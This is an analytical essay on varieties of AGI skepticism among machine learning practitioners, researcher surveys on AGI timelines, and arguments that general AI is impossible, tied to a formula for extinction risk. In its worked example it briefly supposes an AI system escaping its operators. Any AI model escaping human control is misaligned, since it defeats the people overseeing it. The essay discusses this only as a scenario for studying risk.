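# Varieties of AI capability skepticism among machine learning practitioners, and what each implies for extinction risk

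## What are the four doubts, and where does each enter an extinction estimate?

AI capability skepticism is doubt about what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, or when. Some skeptics are practitioners, people who build or research machine learning systems in universities and companies. Many arguments that AI could cause human extinction assume machines much more capable than today's, so a practitioner who does not expect such machines has a reason to worry less. How much less depends on what the practitioner doubts.

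Two practitioners can both say "I doubt AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) and agree about very little. Tim Dettmers, a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, means that it will not come, and his post *Why AGI Will Not Happen* starts from the fact that computation is physical. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to the concept of AGI. They argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, plays chess superbly for a human but poorly by the standard of a chess program. They conclude that "general" is the wrong word for human intelligence and the wrong goal for machines. They propose instead to aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans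 do, and that can also fill the gaps where humans have no skill. If Dettmers is right, the machines at the centre of the extinction debate will never exist, whereas achieving the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose would mean building those machines under another name.

### The four claims and how they fit together

Leaving aside objections to the word, a practitioner who doubts AGI may be making any of four claims:

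- Never: no AI system, built by any method, will ever reach general AI.
- Levelling off: the current paradigm will stop improving before it reaches general AI.
- Decades away: general AI will come, but not for several decades.
- Stalling near human level: general AI will come, but AI will not go far beyond human ability.

The current paradigm is large neural networks trained on large data sets, with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and tool use added. Practitioners dispute whether those additions belong to the paradigm, which affects what "levelling off" means. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), defines the paradigm broadly. It includes growing computation and data, the learning and search that exploit them, new algorithms that make both more efficient, and the tools and agent software built around the models. Very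 little that laboratories do today falls outside that definition. Someone who counts only training on ever more text as the paradigm could conclude from the same progress that the old method had already levelled off and a new one had replaced it.

The same plan states five assumptions about how AI will develop, and three of them conflict with doubts on the list. These three are that the current paradigm continues, that AI keeps improving after it matches the most capable humans, and that timelines are uncertain enough for short ones to be plausible. The plan rightly supports each assumption with its own evidence, because a practitioner could be wrong about a human ceiling and still be right about timelines.

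"Never" is incompatible with stalling near human level, since predicting that stall means accepting that AI will get that far. It is also incompatible with "decades away" in the strict sense given above, which includes an arrival, but not with the looser sense of "not soon, and perhaps not at all". "Never" implies that the current paradigm falls short, because it implies that every paradigm does. The converse is false, since a practitioner may be certain that today's methods will fall short and also expect a different architecture to reach general AI within ten years.

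If today's methods level off, general AI could be decades away, because finding new methods could take a long time. But either claim could be true without the other. Researchers might find new methods quickly, or today's methods might keep improving so slowly that general AI arrives in 2070 using the methods of 2026. Stalling near human level is compatible with either claim, since general AI could come late, from a method nobody has yet invented, and still get no better than a good human expert.

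### Where the thresholds lie

All four claims mention general AI, but researchers differ considerably on how capable a system must be to qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the median human on most cognitive tasks. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), requires a system to be as good as a human expert at basically any cognitive task. The DeepMind safety plan uses the term Exceptional AGI for a system that matches at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, told respondents that AGI meant systems better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A practitioner who thinks AI will reach the level of the median human in five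 years and that of the best scientist in fifty could therefore be called a believer under one definition and a skeptic under another.

The largest surveys of AI researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey asked respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks such as jury service where being human is itself the qualification. HLMI requires more than general AI does because "every task" includes physical work, such as wiring a house, which is a separate milestone in the survey. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The date by which respondents gave even odds was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was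 about automating all occupations, and Grace and colleagues could not say for certain why.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans across nearly all intellectual fields. Systems that excel in a single domain, such as AlphaGo at the board game Go or AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins, do not qualify. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter standard. Their artificial superintelligence has to beat a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies. So if individual systems stall at about the ability of one good researcher, but a million copies together can outdo an entire research field, AI has not stalled in the relevant sense.

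Extinction risk is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans by a stated date, called the horizon and written T. Published figures often measure something slightly different. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so their figures include futures in which everyone survives but nobody has any say. The DeepMind plan covers severe harm, which is broader still, and does not set an exact threshold. Some survey questions also exclude capability doubts. In one question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then asked how good or bad its long-run effects would be. A practitioner who is sure HLMI will never exist has to set that belief aside to answer, and the answer has no horizon.

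### Doubting the machines and trusting the people

Control optimism, the belief that people could keep capable AI under their direction, is separate from all four doubts. It often accompanies capability skepticism because both lead to the conclusion that there is little to fear. Roman Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "We can Always just Turn it Off" under the same heading, although the second objection matters only if superintelligence is possible. In a later survey of the same literature, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort arguments by the kind of mistake they see in them. Under mistakes about time, they discuss both the claim that superintelligence is centuries off, which is a forecast of capability, and the expectation that engineers will learn from early failures and fix them, which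 is a forecast of how people will cope. Bengio answers those who think general AI is impossible, distant or unlikely to lead to superintelligence separately from those who expect AI to be kind or companies to build only well-behaved systems. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and had them rate such statements one by one. The belief that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own went together with the belief that people can just switch them off, and also with a preference for building AGI soon. Wanting AGI soon is different from expecting it soon, but people who want it are unlikely to be unworried because they think it is impossible.

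### The formula

At any horizon T, exactly one of three descriptions fits the highest level that AI has reached. Either no general AI has appeared (N), or general AI has appeared and stayed near human level (H), or AI has become superintelligent (S). Because the cases do not overlap and leave nothing out, extinction risk splits into three parts:

P(extinction by T) = P(N)·r_N + P(H)·r_H + P(S)·r_S

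P(N), P(H) and P(S) are the probabilities of the three cases, and they add up to 1. Each r is a conditional risk, the probability of extinction by T given that AI got that far and no further. P(N)·r_N is the probability that general AI does not arrive by T but AI still kills everyone, for instance because somebody uses a narrower system to design a pathogen. P(H)·r_H is the probability that AI reaches roughly human level, stays there, and causes extinction. P(S)·r_S is the probability that AI reaches superintelligence and causes extinction.

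The formula is an identity of probability theory, so a skeptic and an alarmed colleague can both accept it while disagreeing about its inputs. Capability skepticism is a view about the P's, and control optimism is a view about the r's.

The total is a weighted average of the three conditional risks, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. If r_N is the smallest, as most people would suppose, then even very strong doubt about capability can't bring the estimate below r_N. To go lower, a skeptic has to argue that AI short of general intelligence is itself safe.

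The conditional risks also depend on the horizon. A superintelligence that appears in 2095 has five years to do harm before 2100, compared with sixty for one that appears in 2040. So r_S for 2100 is an average over possible arrival dates, and later dates lower it somewhat even if P(S) is unchanged.

### A worked example

Take 2100 as the horizon and suppose that P(N) is 0.2, P(H) is 0.2 and P(S) is 0.6. Suppose further that r_N is 0.2%, r_H is 1% and r_S is 10%. All six numbers are invented. They are not estimates, nobody should quote them as such, and their only use is to show what each belief does to a total. They give

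0.2 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 0.04% + 0.2% + 6% = 6.24%,

or about 6.2%.

Superintelligence contributes 6 of the 6.24 points, so with these inputs a capability doubt lowers the estimate mainly by reducing the probability of S. It makes little difference where that probability goes. Moving one percentage point from S to N lowers the total by 0.098 points, and moving it from S to H lowers it by 0.09. Someone who doubts general AI but never expected superintelligence would move a point from H to N, which lowers the total by only 0.008. This pattern results from the invented gap between r_H and r_S, and it would be different for someone who thinks human-level AI is nearly as dangerous as superintelligence.

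Control optimism lowers the conditional risks, r_H and r_S. A practitioner who accepts all three P's but halves r_H and r_S arrives at 3.1%. So does a capability skeptic who leaves the conditional risks alone and moves 32 percentage points of probability from S to N. You can't tell from the total which belief produced it, yet different news would change each practitioner's mind. A striking new model should raise the capability skeptic's estimate but need not affect the control optimist's, which should rise if an AI system escaped its operators. One person can also hold both beliefs. Field reports that Yann LeCun, who wrote the paper on superhuman adaptable intelligence with Goldfeder, puts the risk at effectively zero. If the kind of machine that paper calls for arrives before the horizon, a total near zero also requires r_H and r_S to be near zero.

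Changing a definition, by contrast, should not change the estimate. Suppose a practitioner adopts a stricter standard for superintelligence, so that a third of what used to count as S now counts as H, and suppose those machines are as dangerous as before. P(S) falls to 0.4 and P(H) rises to 0.4. But half of H now carries a 1% risk and half a 10% risk, so r_H rises to 5.5%, and the total is 6.24% again. A doubt about superintelligence lowers the estimate only if it concerns the machines themselves rather than the definition. Anyone who takes the P's from a source with a strict definition and the r's from one with a loose definition will get a wrong answer without noticing.

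The same goes for the two practitioners who said "I doubt AGI". Rejecting the word, as Goldfeder and colleagues do, changes no term in the formula. A practitioner who means "never" sets P(N) to 1, which lowers the total to r_N, or 0.2%. If another means "decades away", expects general AI in the 2060s, and otherwise accepts the inputs for 2100, her total stays near 6.2%, or a little lower if the later arrival leaves less time for harm. The two give the same estimate for 2050, because both are sure that no general AI will exist by then, but their estimates for 2100 differ by a factor of about thirty. Bengio groups "impossible" with "centuries in the future", and they also give the same result in the formula for any horizon this century.

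Levelling off is harder to date, because it keeps P(N) high only as long as nobody finds a replacement for current methods. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says there would be much less need for technical defences against severe harm if progress slowed to a crawl before AI became dangerous. It also says that if a new paradigm took over, many of its proposed measures would no longer be suitable and DeepMind would have to rethink its approach from the beginning. A new method could therefore lower P(N) and raise r_H and r_S at the same time.

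| Belief | Term it moves | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Never | P(N) | Sets it to 1 at every horizon |
| Levelling off | P(N) | Raises it until a new method arrives |
| Decades away | P(N) | Raises it at near horizons only |
| Stalling near human level | P(S) and P(H) | Moves probability from P(S) into P(H) |
| Control optimism (not a capability doubt) | r_H and r_S | Lowers both and leaves the P's alone |

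## How many practitioners hold each doubt?

In surveys of AI researchers, between half and three-quarters of respondents doubt that current methods will produce general AI, while about one in twenty-five say that nobody can ever build it. The other two doubts are harder to count. Answers about timing shift by half a century depending on how the question is worded, and hardly any survey questions cover whether progress will stall near human level.

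Most of the figures come from four surveys. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025). Field's survey is another. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys by Grace and colleagues, has polled researchers who have published AI papers since 2016, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round. The online publication Cybernews polled researchers in October 2026, and a Romanian article, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, gives most of the results.

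| Survey | Date | Who answered | Response rate | What counts as the machine in question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Published January 2025 | 111 people, mostly academics | About 10% of 1,090 | AGI: better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists |
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | 475 people, 67% academic, 19% corporate | Not given | AGI, with no definition attached to the result |
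| AI Impacts, as Portfolio reports it | Asked December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 authors from six leading venues | 10% of 19,874 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans |
| Cybernews, as Playtech reports it | 1–9 October 2026 | 103 authors of papers or preprints | Not given | AGI: a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training |

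### Doubt about current methods

AAAI's survey produced the highest figure. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Brookings attributes this to all 475 respondents, but fewer may have answered the question, because people chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning robots and other systems with a physical body. If only 31% answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on about 147 answers. Sampling error would then be roughly seven points either way, which still leaves a clear majority. Self-selection is the bigger worry, because people who choose to answer questions about AGI may view it differently from their colleagues. AAAI warns of self-selection in discussing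 the embodied AI answers.

Answers can also depend on how respondents interpret "scaling up". A researcher who expects reinforcement learning and better memory to produce AGI might answer "unlikely" if she takes the phrase to mean larger models, and "likely" if she takes it to mean everything that laboratories now do.

The 76% figure also can't be converted into a value for P(N), the probability that no general AI arrives by the horizon. It is a share of people, and they were judging only one route to general AI. A researcher who gives scaling a one-in-ten chance could still put P(N) for 2100 at 0.2, as in the worked example, if she expects somebody to find another route.

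In the same survey, respondents who took the reasoning questions estimated how much of a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. AAAI reports that 61.8% said at least half. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* attributes this view to over 60% of researchers, although only people who had picked the topic answered. The result also counts as doubt about the current paradigm only if that paradigm excludes symbolic methods. A language model that hands a proof to a logic program is already partly symbolic, and DeepMind's broad definition of the paradigm includes such tools.

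Field asked whether "existing ML paradigms" (ML is machine learning) can produce AGI. The phrase covers more than scaling, yet only 27% of respondents agreed. The rest did not necessarily disagree, because the five-point scale had a neutral midpoint. The average answer was 2.54, between disagreement and neutrality. Field's demanding definition of AGI may account for some of the doubt. Safety researchers were the only professional group with an average above the midpoint, at 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. But the survey included at most ten safety researchers, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

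Cybernews offered three answers about AGI. According to Playtech, 52.4% of respondents said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% that they are enough. The 52.4% is well below AAAI's 76%. Some researchers may have changed their minds in the nineteen months between the two publications, but the figures would look much the same if nobody had, because the polls offered different answers. A researcher who gives current methods a 30% chance would choose "might be enough" in the Cybernews poll and "unlikely" in AAAI's. The two less confident answers to Cybernews add up to 78.6%, close to AAAI's figure.

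The Cybernews poll also shows that people can doubt current methods without expecting a long wait. In total, 66% said that AGI already exists (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%). Since 52.4% said that AGI needs a breakthrough, at least 18% of the sample must have said both that it needs one and that it is here or at most five years away. Presumably nearly all of them expect the breakthrough soon. For them, doubt about current methods barely changes P(N), even for a horizon as near as 2035.

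### Why so few say "never"

Four of the 103 Cybernews respondents (3.9%) said that AGI cannot be achieved. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, but that is still far below the share who want a breakthrough. Three respondents (2.9%) said that AI will never improve itself with little human help.

Much larger shares express doubt when the question is easier to answer "no" to. Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, 24% disagreed, and the rest were neutral. The survey defined AGI as a system at least as good as humans at most tasks and set no date. Respondents could disagree without thinking AGI impossible, since war, regulation or a loss of funding might prevent it even if nothing in physics or computer science does. So the 24% includes both people who think AGI will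 never come and people who just don't think it is certain.

Saying "needs a breakthrough" requires less than saying "never", which means ruling out every method that anyone might invent. A practitioner only has to notice something that today's systems do badly and doubt that extending current methods will fix it. Researchers work on such shortcomings, so unsurprisingly many of them believe a breakthrough is needed. The belief is also comfortable for them because it implies that research still matters.

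Some statements that sound like "never" are about a particular method. One of Field's respondents wrote that neural techniques, including language models, could not "ever" produce AGI, which leaves other methods open. Similarly, most respondents to the survey in AAAI's report doubted scaling, but the report's chapter on embodied AI says that there seem so far to be no intrinsic obstacles to building agents with human-level performance or better.

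### How far away researchers think it is

The AI Impacts surveys give the longest record of forecast dates. The combined forecast in 2016 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. According to Portfolio, that date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, which cut the time until that date from 45 years to 18.

Changes in wording do not explain this. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. But the sample grew from about 700 participants from two venues in 2022 to 2,778 from six in 2023. The largest jump came between those two surveys, so the wider sample could explain part of it. ChatGPT, released in the same interval, could also have contributed, and Field credits it with a significant effect on how researchers saw progress. The five-year shift between the 2023 and 2024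 surveys is harder to attribute to sampling, because both drew on six venues.

Researchers had given similar dates before. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. A short version of the poll had already appeared in 2014. Its respondents were different from those in the later surveys, so the match is only weak evidence that the forecasts of 2016 and 2022 were unusually late and that part of the recent movement reversed an earlier drift toward later dates.

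These dates don't show how many people hold the "decades away" doubt. A 50% chance by 2042 could come from a field where everyone expects HLMI around then, or from one split between people who say 2030 and people who say 2090. AI Impacts notes that individuals disagreed a lot in the 2023 survey. The combined forecast that year was also wide, with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Field found that 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", but this statement combines a forecast with a judgement. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 and thinks that worth preparing for would disagree, even though she thinks AGI is far away. Academics averaged 3.18 on the five-point scale, industry professionals 2.93 and safety researchers 1.86. The Cybernews poll gives a rough upper limit. In that poll, 66% said that AGI exists or will within five years and 3.9% said it can't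 be achieved, which leaves 30%. At most 30% can therefore have chosen a date decades away, and some of them may have chosen one only six or seven years away, or no date at all. However, Cybernews used a much looser definition than AI Impacts and asked almost two years later.

### Why the dates for tasks and jobs differ by 56 years

AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. In the latest round, respondents gave even odds of this by 2098, 56 years after the date for HLMI. The two dates are inconsistent. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, and the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks.

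The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That doesn't fit the question, since Grace and colleagues asked about feasibility, but respondents may have considered deployment anyway. The word "occupation" brings to mind licences, trade unions and patients who want a human doctor, and a busy researcher might not ignore these even when instructed to.

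Two other differences between the questions could help explain the gap. The HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the question about occupations did not. The occupations question also came after a series of questions about particular jobs, and picturing how a machine would replace a surgeon may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. According to Portfolio, the researchers behind the latest round still do not know why the gap is so large, though they think definitions and wording contribute. The gap shrank from 105 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

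The choice of question has a large effect on an estimate of extinction risk. Suppose that someone takes 2098 as the even-odds date for general AI. P(N) for 2100 then rises from 0.2 to about 0.5. If superintelligence remains three times as likely as a stall near human level, as in the worked example, P(H) is 0.125 and P(S) is 0.375, and the total becomes

0.5 × 0.2% + 0.125 × 1% + 0.375 × 10% = 3.975%,

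or about 4%, instead of 6.2%. More than a third of the estimate disappears because of a choice between two questions that ought to have had nearly the same answer. The HLMI date is the better guide for this purpose. Even that should be late for general AI, which need not do physical work.

### What the surveys say about a stall near human level

The Cybernews poll comes closest to measuring this doubt. It defined superintelligence as AI that considerably exceeds the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, 69.6% of respondents said that superintelligence needs a breakthrough, and 52.4% said that AGI does. So at least one respondent in six thinks superintelligence needs a breakthrough but doesn't think, or is less sure, that AGI needs one.

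Few of them need to believe that AI will stop there. Playtech reports that 20.6% expected superintelligence in six to ten years, 12.7% thought it might take more than 25, and 5.9% said it already exists. A respondent who expects a stall that ends with a breakthrough in 2034 would lower P(S) for 2030 but hardly at all for 2100.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviewees agreed that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly, but the academics were more skeptical than staff at frontier laboratories that this would lead to explosive growth. Someone can doubt that AI will improve quickly without doubting how capable it will eventually become. An academic who expects AI to improve steadily for forty years can have the same P(S) for 2100 as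 a colleague who expects all of that improvement within two years.

### Who is missing from the samples

These surveys probably under-represent staff at frontier laboratories, which build the most capable systems. AI Impacts finds its respondents through papers at academic venues. Portfolio reports that these laboratories have published less and less there, and that the AI Impacts researchers think their survey under-samples them as a result. Two-thirds of the respondents in both AAAI and Field were academics.

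If the interviews are a guide, surveying more laboratory staff would reveal less doubt, at least about rapid progress beyond human level. The headcounts might not change much, though. If AAAI's survey missed frontier staff completely, they make up a tenth of all practitioners, and all of them reject the majority view, including them would lower the 76% to 68%. Their absence matters more if their opinions deserve extra weight. They see systems before release and know which experiments failed, which is a reason to give them more weight. But people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and many of them gain financially if investors share the expectation. Field's industry group was slightly less confident in existing methods than his academics were, but with no more than 18 people it is too small to settle anything, and "industry" includes many engineers who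 don't work on frontier models.

The Cybernews poll is the most recent of the four surveys, as the other three all collected their answers before the spring of 2025. It is also the weakest in other ways. With 103 respondents, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, even before accounting for who chose to reply. Respondents could qualify with just a preprint, which need not pass review. Alliancy places the poll in a period of growing tension over AI safety, after an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned and spoken of human extinction. People with strong views in either direction were probably the most likely to answer.

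Skeptics may also decline surveys because they dislike the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective, and argues that this framing itself promotes the idea of an existential threat. His objection applies mainly to the questions about extinction, but if people who find those questions absurd refuse the whole survey, it also loses the late dates they would have given.

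In the paper on that survey, Katja Grace and colleagues defend their sample by saying that they took significant steps to limit and measure bias, and that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is useful evidence that the sample didn't, for example, contain far too many junior people. It can't rule out the problem that Dietterich's refusal illustrates, because skeptics could drop out at the same rate in every group and response rates would still be similar across groups. It also doesn't answer his complaint about framing. New wording might, but AI Impacts would then lose the comparison with earlier rounds, which is the main strength of its series.

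The wording of a survey question can also favour skeptics. Dietterich sat on the panel behind AAAI's report, whose survey asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would be enough. Few researchers, even at the frontier laboratories, would say that scale alone is enough.

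## Could general AI be impossible?

Only about one in twenty-five AI researchers says that nobody can ever build general AI. If they are right, extinction risk falls further than under any other kind of capability skepticism. Some who hold this view argue that mathematics cannot capture a mind. Others accept that a computer could in principle do what a mind does, but argue that finding the right program would take an impossible amount of computation. A few say that "general intelligence" is meaningless, so there is nothing to build.

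### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate a case they first made in a 2022 book. Barry Smith is a philosopher. Jobst Landgrebe counts as a practitioner because he founded a company that builds AI systems for businesses.

They argue that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only with an adequate mathematical model of that system, because computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system: a living body in a natural and social environment. The parts of such a system depend on one another, its behaviour changes with context, and it evolves without ever settling into equilibrium. Mathematics can model systems like this only partially, approximately and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program will do everything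 a mind does, however fast the computer.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from Ole Peters to show how these averages can differ. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, money grows by 5% a round, because half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But a player who wins as often as she loses will lose about 5% a round, because every two rounds multiply her money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Nearly everyone ends up poor, while a few very lucky players pull the average up.

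Machine learning relies on a related assumption, that the cases a model meets after training come from the same distribution as its training examples. Developers train a model until it makes few errors on those examples, and the theory that predicts few errors on later cases depends on this assumption. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations outside any distribution that anyone could have sampled, in which case good results in training would guarantee nothing about later performance.

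The lack of a guarantee that a system will work does not make it impossible. No medical school can guarantee that its graduates will cope with a disease that nobody has seen before, yet many of them do. A lack of ergodicity does not by itself prevent modelling either, since two lines of arithmetic completely describe Peters's gamble. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. But they also accept that language models are partial models that get syntax mostly right, even if they miss some fundamental principles, so human behaviour has at least some patterns that a machine can learn. They still need to show that no combination of partial models could be enough for general AI.

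The usual reply to these arguments is that brains are physical systems and already have general intelligence. The strictest version relies on a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If a brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that minds are physical but reject the inference. They point out that the principle is a conjecture, and they add that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the brain's surroundings, and that nobody could measure all of this. Even an exact simulation, they say, would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

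The point about measurement is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a brain particle by particle, but today's AI developers aren't trying to. The point about a single course of events weakens Landgrebe and Smith's own case, because every person also has only a single course of events to learn from. People handle situations in which they have no model that predicts their whole environment. Landgrebe and Smith even define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to such situations without preparation, and they credit the human brain with it. So at least one kind of physical object can handle a complex world without modelling it completely, though this doesn't show that engineers can find a design for another.

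William Rapaport, an AI researcher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He argues that the book shows at most a practical impossibility with present mathematics. Its argument covers every "known type of mathematical model", but a proof would also have to cover types that nobody has invented. He also doubts that AI needs a perfect model. Human drivers don't make exact predictions, and a self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents than they do is good enough. He says AI researchers mostly want simulation, which matches what a mind does, and don't need emulation, which also matches how the mind does it.

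Landgrebe and Smith now accept that simulation may be possible in principle, but claim that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what all future mathematicians and engineers will achieve, so it can't be as certain as a theorem.

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from test scores, citing OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Memorised answers inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which lowers them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests don't prove their thesis, and that models still make measurable, if more modest, progress on tests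 that resist memorisation. They predict that machines will fail once testers keep renewing the test material and keep it out of training data. Others can check this claim, and the progress that Landgrebe and Smith concede already counts somewhat against it.

### A claimed proof that learning would take too long

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant much more to the other side. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is computation, so that a program for it exists. They claim to prove that finding the program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic amount would be enough. Three of the six work in cognitive science, and the other three in logic, computer science and philosophy. On the whole they study computation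 and minds and don't build machine learning systems.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI and works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. The examples contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has yet invented, as long as the finished program fits in her computer's memory. The standard for success is also very low. With some reasonable probability, her method has to produce a program A that satisfies

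Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, A(s) is what the program does in it, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The fraction is how often a random choice would match something a person might do. The program only has to beat that rate by ε(n), which can be tiny as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Real engineers have worse data and aim higher, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the real task must be at least as hard.

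They then connect Ingenia's task to an abstract problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The problem supplies strings of n binary digits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise. Either some short and efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does meaningfully better than guessing. The task is to find out which. The proof goes as follows:

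1. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Feed it the strings as if they were situations and the labels as if they were human behaviour.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the whole process several times, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats guessing, a perfect predictor must exist, because the promise excludes anything in between. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no such predictor, since the method would have found something better than guessing.

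Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So, the argument runs, she cannot have such a method.

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto objects to the second step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that a method for learning human behaviour need not work on arbitrary labelled strings. The proof requires only that a computer can efficiently generate samples from the distribution of data, but human behaviour has far more structure than that. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the images that people react to have a structure of their own. Ingenia's method might therefore succeed on people and fail on Hirahara's strings, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does establish that some patterns are easy to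 compute but impossible to learn efficiently, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

To show the gap, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the proof would also show that no one can train a computer to classify those photographs, although researchers did so in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

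Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour contains unlearnable patterns. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as those used in cryptography, produce output that no learner can predict. Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the proof. Working memory is small, so people use pen and paper for long calculations, and data that include the written steps may be much easier to learn from. Someone who encrypts a message with a secret random key does behave unpredictably, but predicting the message from data that omit the key is an uninteresting task, because a human observer couldn't do it either and wouldn't be considered less intelligent for failing.

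A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method. Convolutional networks, the design behind the 2012 success, seem to learn photographs easily because their structure suits photographs. Proving that human-like AI is unlearnable would mean showing that no design suits human behaviour in the same way, which requires a precise mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has. The claim about ideal conditions fails for a related reason. Perfect data make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but Ingenia's method must work on any distribution, which is harder than working only on human behaviour.

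The objection is convincing, and it appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof. But it leaves the question open, because Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds a version of the point about physical brains. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable, or something extraordinarily unlikely happened here. But intractability describes how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets bigger. Evolution produced human minds at one particular size, using a whole planet and billions of years. This shows that the resources needed are finite, but not that a company could obtain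 them.

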